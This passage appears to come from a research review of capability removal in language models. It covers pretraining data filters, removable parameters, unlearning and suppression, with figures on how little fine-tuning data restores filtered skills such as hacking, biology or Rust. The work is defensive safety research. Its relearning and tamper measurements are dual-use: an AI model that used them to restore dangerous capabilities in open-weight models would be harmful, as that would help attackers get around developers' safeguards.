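The uncertain examples make the method tolerant of classifier mistakes. Suppose the unwanted subject is biology and the classifier fails to recognise an article about enzymes. The article could change any parameter, but the removable ones have already specialised in biology and store most of what the model learns from it. Deleting them therefore removes much of that knowledge too. With an ordinary filter, the whole model learns from every document the filter misses, so that knowledge can't be deleted in the same way.

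Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Their model had 64 million parameters, and about 3% of the attention heads and hidden units in each layer were removable. They knew the language of every story, so they could leave some of the Spanish ones unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model became much better at Spanish when even a few Spanish stories slipped through, but it improved more slowly with removable parameters. They measured the gradients and confirmed that the unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the removable parameters. However, the model was worse at English than one trained on filtered data.

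In models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the permanent parameters as model size increased. If this trend continued, mislabelled data would matter less in much larger models. But the tested models are so small that the trend is weak evidence about frontier systems.

A second experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A classifier sorted the articles by subject, so the labelling errors were realistic. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, removable parameters, with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on other subjects, their method left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did. The model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

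They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched the loss of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, which removes knowledge after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million |

Deleting the neighbouring subjects as well as biology delayed relearning by only about 8%. This is mild evidence that text on related topics doesn't supply much of the missing knowledge, although loss on biology articles is a broad measure that could hide differences in particular skills. Removable parameters were no better than the strict filter at preventing relearning, but they let the model learn more from the neighbouring subjects.

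### Toxicity and influence scores

Filtering has been less reliable for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text before training. In both, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of those models and found that filtering did not consistently protect against fine-tuning.

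O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs only a general idea of what insults look like to be toxic, and that a lot of ordinary text supplies this. They suggest that a scientific fact is more specific and appears in relatively few documents, so deleting those documents can keep the model from learning it. This hypothesis fits the difficulty that Rosser and Lee had in filtering out general habits of style, though refusal was an exception.

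*IF-Guide* (2025), one of the few attempts to use influence scores on pretraining data, also concerned toxicity. It found that standard influence functions were poor at identifying the harmful training documents, so it scored individual tokens by their contribution to toxic output and changed the training objective to suppress the highest-scoring tokens. This made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did. A model with 7.5 times fewer parameters could compute the scores, which partly addresses the problem of how much compute influence functions need.

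The result shows that influence scores can guide changes to pretraining. But it gives little evidence about the effect of deleting the selected tokens, because suppression trains the model against them. It also doesn't show whether the same scores could find the sources of dangerous knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, but kept general coding (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The company was about to publish the model's parameters and wanted to limit its usefulness to hackers.

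*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot saw its model become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase that follows the main pretraining run, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both.

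Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, and it gets three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores of the previous model and a rival:

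| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it slightly behind a rival that anyone could already use. But the score still rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next, compared with 57.2 points without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

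General coding skill probably accounts for much of the rest. To exploit a flaw, a model must read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, run experiments and correct its own mistakes. It learns all of this from ordinary programming and debugging. In that case, the coding data are indirect evidence for hacking, and a developer can't remove them without ruining the product. K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skill, scoring 61.2% on Moonshot's own long coding benchmark, up from 55.95% for K3, according to the Kimi blog.

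There are two other possible explanations. The filter may have missed some of the security material. The removal also came late, since the company describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its main pretraining run, and more reinforcement learning may have made it better at using that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* filtered every phase of training, so the weaker result for Kimi doesn't show that pretraining filters fail for skills such as hacking. Separating the explanations would require a model that had never trained on security text but had the same general coding ability.

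Moonshot's comparison also lacks two of the figures needed to judge a removal. Maier notes that the launch post gives no information about the training data, so the share removed is unknown. The coding scores don't show whether the removal damaged general coding, because they compare K3.1 Pro with K3 and other companies' models, not with the version that kept the security material.

The released model was still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested it on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had released in June, and neither completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was the first model with downloadable parameters to reach that level, even though Moonshot had removed the material it considered most relevant.

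## How much must be removed and how easily the capability returns

Moonshot's comparison couldn't separate the effect of a skill's own data from the effect of the rest of the training data. To separate these effects, Marosi and Antal (2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*) trained many models that learned from different amounts of one skill's data, then restored the data and measured how quickly the skill appeared.

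### Withholding one skill

In their main example, chess, Marosi and Antal trained language models on online games, with one token per move, and withheld the skill of getting out of check. The player to move is in check on about 7% of boards, and the rules then allow only moves that end the check. Marosi and Antal left every move in the text but included only a random fraction f of the replies to check in the training loss. Rathi and Radford had masked medical tokens in the same way. Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment with the board game Othello, nested brackets, SMILES (a text notation for molecules) and web text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

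Larger or longer-trained models are better at almost everything, including skills whose examples they never learned from. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models with the same background loss, which is the average prediction error on held-out text that doesn't involve the withheld skill. They measure it in nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. Models of different sizes had nearly the same level of skill at a given background loss, so a difference in skill between two models with equal background loss should come from withholding the examples.

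Masking nine-tenths of the replies to check from the training loss delayed the model's ability to answer check in chess. A model with 9.7 million parameters had to improve its background loss by a further 0.40 nats to reach the same competence. Masking the same number of random moves caused no delay. The delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. Deleting whole games that contained a check, which is closer to what a document filter does, caused 78% to 87% as much delay as masking when both left the same share of replies.

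### What the other data teach

A 64-million-parameter chess model that had not learned from any replies to check put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check. But it had learned a lot about how to choose among legal replies. When at least two replies were legal, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained on everything and 30% for a random choice.

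This model's training text still contained the replies, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks. These models ranked the legal replies almost as well. To test whether the rankings depended on the position, the researchers found pairs of boards on which the same two moves are possible but each is legal on only one board. A model with 163 million parameters ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 78% of pairs. A model that always ranked the same move higher would have scored zero, and models trained on the full data scored at least 93%.

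Part of this knowledge came from closely related positions, in which the player isn't in check but some moves are illegal because they would expose the king to attack. Removing these positions from the loss reduced the rest of the corpus's contribution to the skill by 63%, whereas removing random sets of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%. These positions provide indirect evidence of the kind Dai and colleagues found for grammar, and a filter that looks only for checks would keep them.

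### The share of examples that must go

Marosi and Antal derive a formula for the effect of a partial removal. They assume that a prediction works like a weighted vote among relevant training examples. The skill's own examples have weight f, and the rest of the corpus has a fixed weight. The odds of a correct answer (its probability divided by that of a wrong one) then lie on a straight line between the odds for a model trained on none of the skill's examples and the odds for a model trained on all of them:

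odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

They call the contribution of the rest of the corpus the corpus support, t, and define it by

t / (1 + t) = odds(0) / odds(1)

If a model with none of the examples has 13% of the full model's odds, t is 0.15. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

change in log odds = ln[(f + t) / (1 + t)]

A logit is one unit of log odds. A drop of one logit divides the odds by about 2.7, which lowers a 90% probability to 77%.

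The published formula gives the drop for a chosen share of examples. Inverting it gives the share to keep for a chosen drop d:

f = (1 + t) e⁻ᵈ − t

In the chess models, t was about 0.15 early in training, at a background loss of 2.8 nats, and about 0.015 later, at 1.85 nats. The table applies the inverted formula to a single test position with each of these values:

| Drop in log odds | Examples to remove if t = 0.15 | Examples to remove if t = 0.015 |
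|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | over 99% | 88% |
| 3 | impossible | 96% |

Even removing every example lowers the log odds by only 2.0 when t is 0.15, and by 4.2 when t is 0.015. If the full model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, removing every example lowers this to 54% in the first case and 12% in the second.

These figures suggest that a small removal is unlikely to be enough. Removing a tenth of the examples lowers a probability of 90% only to about 89%. Removing the last few examples has a far larger effect. With t = 0.015, removing the first nine tenths lowers the log odds by 2.2, and removing the final tenth lowers them by another 2.0. A filter that misses a few per cent of the relevant data therefore loses much of its possible effect.

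However, Marosi and Antal removed examples at random. If some examples teach much more than others, removing those first could weaken the skill as much with fewer removals, so the table doesn't give the size of a minimal removal set. If the formula holds, the table does give an upper limit on how much removing the skill's own examples can weaken it, whichever ones are chosen, because the rest of the corpus still supports the skill.

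### How well the formula fits

The table describes single positions, and a score averaged over many positions changes less for the same drop in logits. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 at half the positions and 0.50 at the other half, for an average of 0.745. A drop of one logit at every position lowers these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.27. The average falls to 0.62, a drop of only 0.58 logits, because the probability barely changes where the model was nearly certain.

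In the chess models, the pooled score fell 0.55 to 0.67 times as much as the formula gives for one position. With a factor of 0.6 and t = 0.15, lowering the pooled score by one logit would require removing about 93% of the examples instead of 73%.

After allowing for pooling, the formula predicted the chess results very well. Marosi and Antal took t from a model trained on none of the replies to check, without fitting anything to the models trained on some of them. The typical error was 0.04 logits for 9.7-million-parameter models and 0.09 for 64-million-parameter models. They also tested 7-billion-parameter models trained on 30% of the statements naming a country's capital, where the error was 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between two training runs.

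The formula did much worse on other skills. The errors were 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in Othello, SMILES and web text, and 1.7 for matching brackets. When the researchers fitted the support and the pooling factor to each skill, the errors fell to between 0.10 and 0.42. The general pattern of diminishing effects seems to hold widely, but the percentages in the table are reliable only for skills that behave like escaping check, and nobody has measured t for a dangerous capability.

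### How little data brings a skill back

To measure how quickly models relearned the capability, Marosi and Antal put the withheld replies back into the loss at different points in training. They counted the tokens a model needed before it gave legal replies a total probability of 0.6, and divided by the number an untrained model of the same size needed.

From the most advanced checkpoint of each run, relearning took at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens needed from scratch. In one model with 64 million parameters, that meant about 270,000 tokens, or two training steps. The saved checkpoints didn't include the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers first spent 50 steps rebuilding it and warming up, using data without the withheld replies. Counting those steps raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%. The lower figures better measure how much relevant data someone would need.

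To test whether the trained models were simply quick to learn any new rule, Marosi and Antal replaced the correct replies using one fixed shuffling of the move labels. The shuffled rule was as predictable as the real one but made no sense as chess, and new models needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the shuffled rule as for the real one, so much of the reduction in tokens came from what they had already learned about chess. Some of the reduction was more general, since one model with 9.7 million parameters needed nearly 13 times as many tokens for the shuffled rule as for the real one, but only about a tenth of the number needed to learn the shuffled rule from scratch.

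The filtered model's own score was a poor predictor of how much retraining it needed to regain the skill. A SMILES model trained with ring-closing digits excluded from the loss gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after those digits were returned to the loss, the probability was 0.36. The performance of a model trained on all the skill's data, measured at the same background loss, was a better predictor. Among models with scores near the floor, it correctly ranked 85% of pairs by the retraining they needed, compared with 53% for the filtered model's own score, which was barely better than guessing. A developer who finds no sign of a capability in a filtered model therefore learns little about how soon someone could restore it.

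### A programming language at 7 billion parameters

The largest test closest to real filtering concerned Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal filtered the training documents of a 7-billion-parameter model until only 3% of the usual amount of Rust remained. The model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They continued training it on the unfiltered corpus and compared the tokens it needed with those the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch:

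| Share of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens, relative to training from scratch |
|---|---|
| Half | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 13% |

Rust made up about 0.2% of this text, so the model closed half the gap with roughly 21,000 tokens of Rust. But it had already been trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed. Counting those, it needed 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model, so the 2.1% partly reflects the filter's misses.

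Useful programming ability returned more slowly than vocabulary. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's functions compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 126 million tokens, the filtered model had closed over three quarters of the gap in term accuracy, but only 20% of its functions compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Each model was trained only once, and neither was very good at Rust. Still, the result suggests that relearning shouldn't be judged by a simple prediction test, which may show recovery well before the model can do anything useful.

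These results seem hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of the pretraining data, whereas their Rust test used up to 13%. But most of that 13% was not Rust. The test contained only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust, far less than the amount of biology used in *Deep Ignorance*. A more likely explanation is that other programming languages teach a model much of what it needs for Rust, whereas it has to learn many biological facts one at a time. The Rust test also measured how well the model predicted common terms, while the biology test measured its answers to specialised questions.

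In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that excluding data doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that measured tamper resistance can depend heavily on how the test is set up.

### Why the gap widens while relearning gets cheaper

Rathi and Radford measured a compute slowdown that grew with model size, but their larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to catch up. Marosi and Antal attribute both trends to general progress.

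A chess model learns more from each example of the skill as it improves. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of escaping check grew fivefold in models trained on all the replies but only 1.5-fold in models trained on none. Corpus support, t, therefore fell, even though the models were learning more of the skill from the rest of the corpus than before. A lower t means removing the skill's data leaves a larger gap.

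The same progress prepares the filtered model to learn quickly once the removed data are restored. In chess and web text, the data needed to relearn the capability fell about tenfold for each logit by which a fully trained model at the same background loss exceeded the target level. In SMILES, it fell about fourfold. If further training raises the unfiltered model's log odds by one logit and leaves the filtered model's unchanged, the gap widens by one logit and the filter looks more effective. But the filtered chess model then needs only about a tenth as much data as before to reach the original level.

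The trend with model size was clear for reaching a fixed level of skill, but it didn't appear when Marosi and Antal measured how much data closed half the gap to the unfiltered model. They withheld astronomy, Rust or Chinese from 12 models with 20 million to 300 million parameters. Eleven closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the relevant tokens needed from scratch. Catching up with an unfiltered model is a harder target, because that model has also improved.

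### Removing a skill after training

A developer can also train on all the data and then try to remove the unwanted skill, which is called unlearning. This avoids a second pretraining run and can make the model appear to have very little of that skill, but the skill usually returns faster than it does after filtering.

Marosi and Antal compared the two approaches in chess. They removed the ability to escape check from trained models in three ways: continuing training without the relevant examples, training to increase the loss on them, and disrupting the models' internal representations of those positions. They then returned the examples to the training data. Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it and started from the same score. The ratio was 4 to 11 in SMILES. It was only 0.8 to 2.7 in a test of grammar in web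 text, where two of the methods had failed to reduce the skill to the level of a model that never learned it.

Some chess models that had been trained to increase the loss on replies to check regained the skill without seeing those replies again. Twelve steps of training on other chess moves restored their competence to between 0.81 and 0.91, but barely changed models that had never learned from the replies. Imperfect filtering also made the skill easier to recover, though to a lesser extent. Models whose training data kept 3% of the replies needed a quarter as much training to relearn the skill as models whose data kept none.

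Rathi and Radford also found filtering harder to reverse than unlearning, but how much harder depended on the filter. To restore the medical ability of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles activations. The ratio was 3 when Rathi and Radford masked the loss on medical tokens and 13 when they also replaced those tokens with placeholders. In the biology test by Shilov and colleagues, described earlier, the ratio was about 7.

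Newer unlearning methods may narrow the difference. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a data set from trained models, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the removed material. Throughout this relearning, models treated with the best method stayed close to a model that had never seen the removed data. But the test used little relearning data, and it measured how easily a model could complete particular answers, not whether it had regained a broad capability.

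### Training against the removed data

Deleting a skill's examples reduces their weight to zero, but the rest of the corpus still supports the skill. A developer can go further by giving some of the removed examples a negative weight, so that the model learns to predict them badly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this during pretraining, with medicine as the unwanted subject.

They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the top-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of the tokens. They kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a batch of this text. In its simplest form, the suppression step is

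θ ← θ + c η ∇L(medical text, θ)

where η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, so adding it raises the loss.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached that level fastest. The table gives the tokens required, in millions. They applied RMU to the filtered models after pretraining, using the same amount of medical text as the suppression steps.

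| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning the capability took 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering alone. RMU increased the training needed only 1.5 times, although it had made the model very bad at predicting medical papers before relearning began.

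Timing seems to explain much of the difference. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also trained a finished model against the same documents, with a penalty to protect its other abilities. This increased the training needed to relearn medicine by only 6%, compared with a 13.5-fold increase when they suppressed medicine throughout pretraining. They don't know why the earlier intervention lasts longer.

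Suppression added about 2% to the computation, since it took one extra step in every 50. It needed 33% to 50% more memory, because the researchers kept separate optimiser statistics for suppression steps and ordinary training steps. Sharing the statistics did far more damage to biology performance and did not improve resistance to relearning.

The side effects on other subjects were small but measurable. In the largest model, suppression raised the loss on general text by 0.01 relative to the unfiltered model, while document filtering alone lowered it by 0.02. Suppression raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU.

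The 20-fold advantage depends on how much of the capability must return before the attack counts as finished. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the largest model to about 16 million tokens and measured its loss on medical exam questions. It still did worse than the model with document filtering alone, as intended, but no worse than the model with token filtering. Combining token filtering with suppression might last longer, but they didn't test it. They also pretrained each model only once, and results for medicine may not hold for a more dangerous subject.

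2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.010% of the pretraining data. The earlier filtering deleted a fifth of the corpus. It caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it deleted weren't medical.
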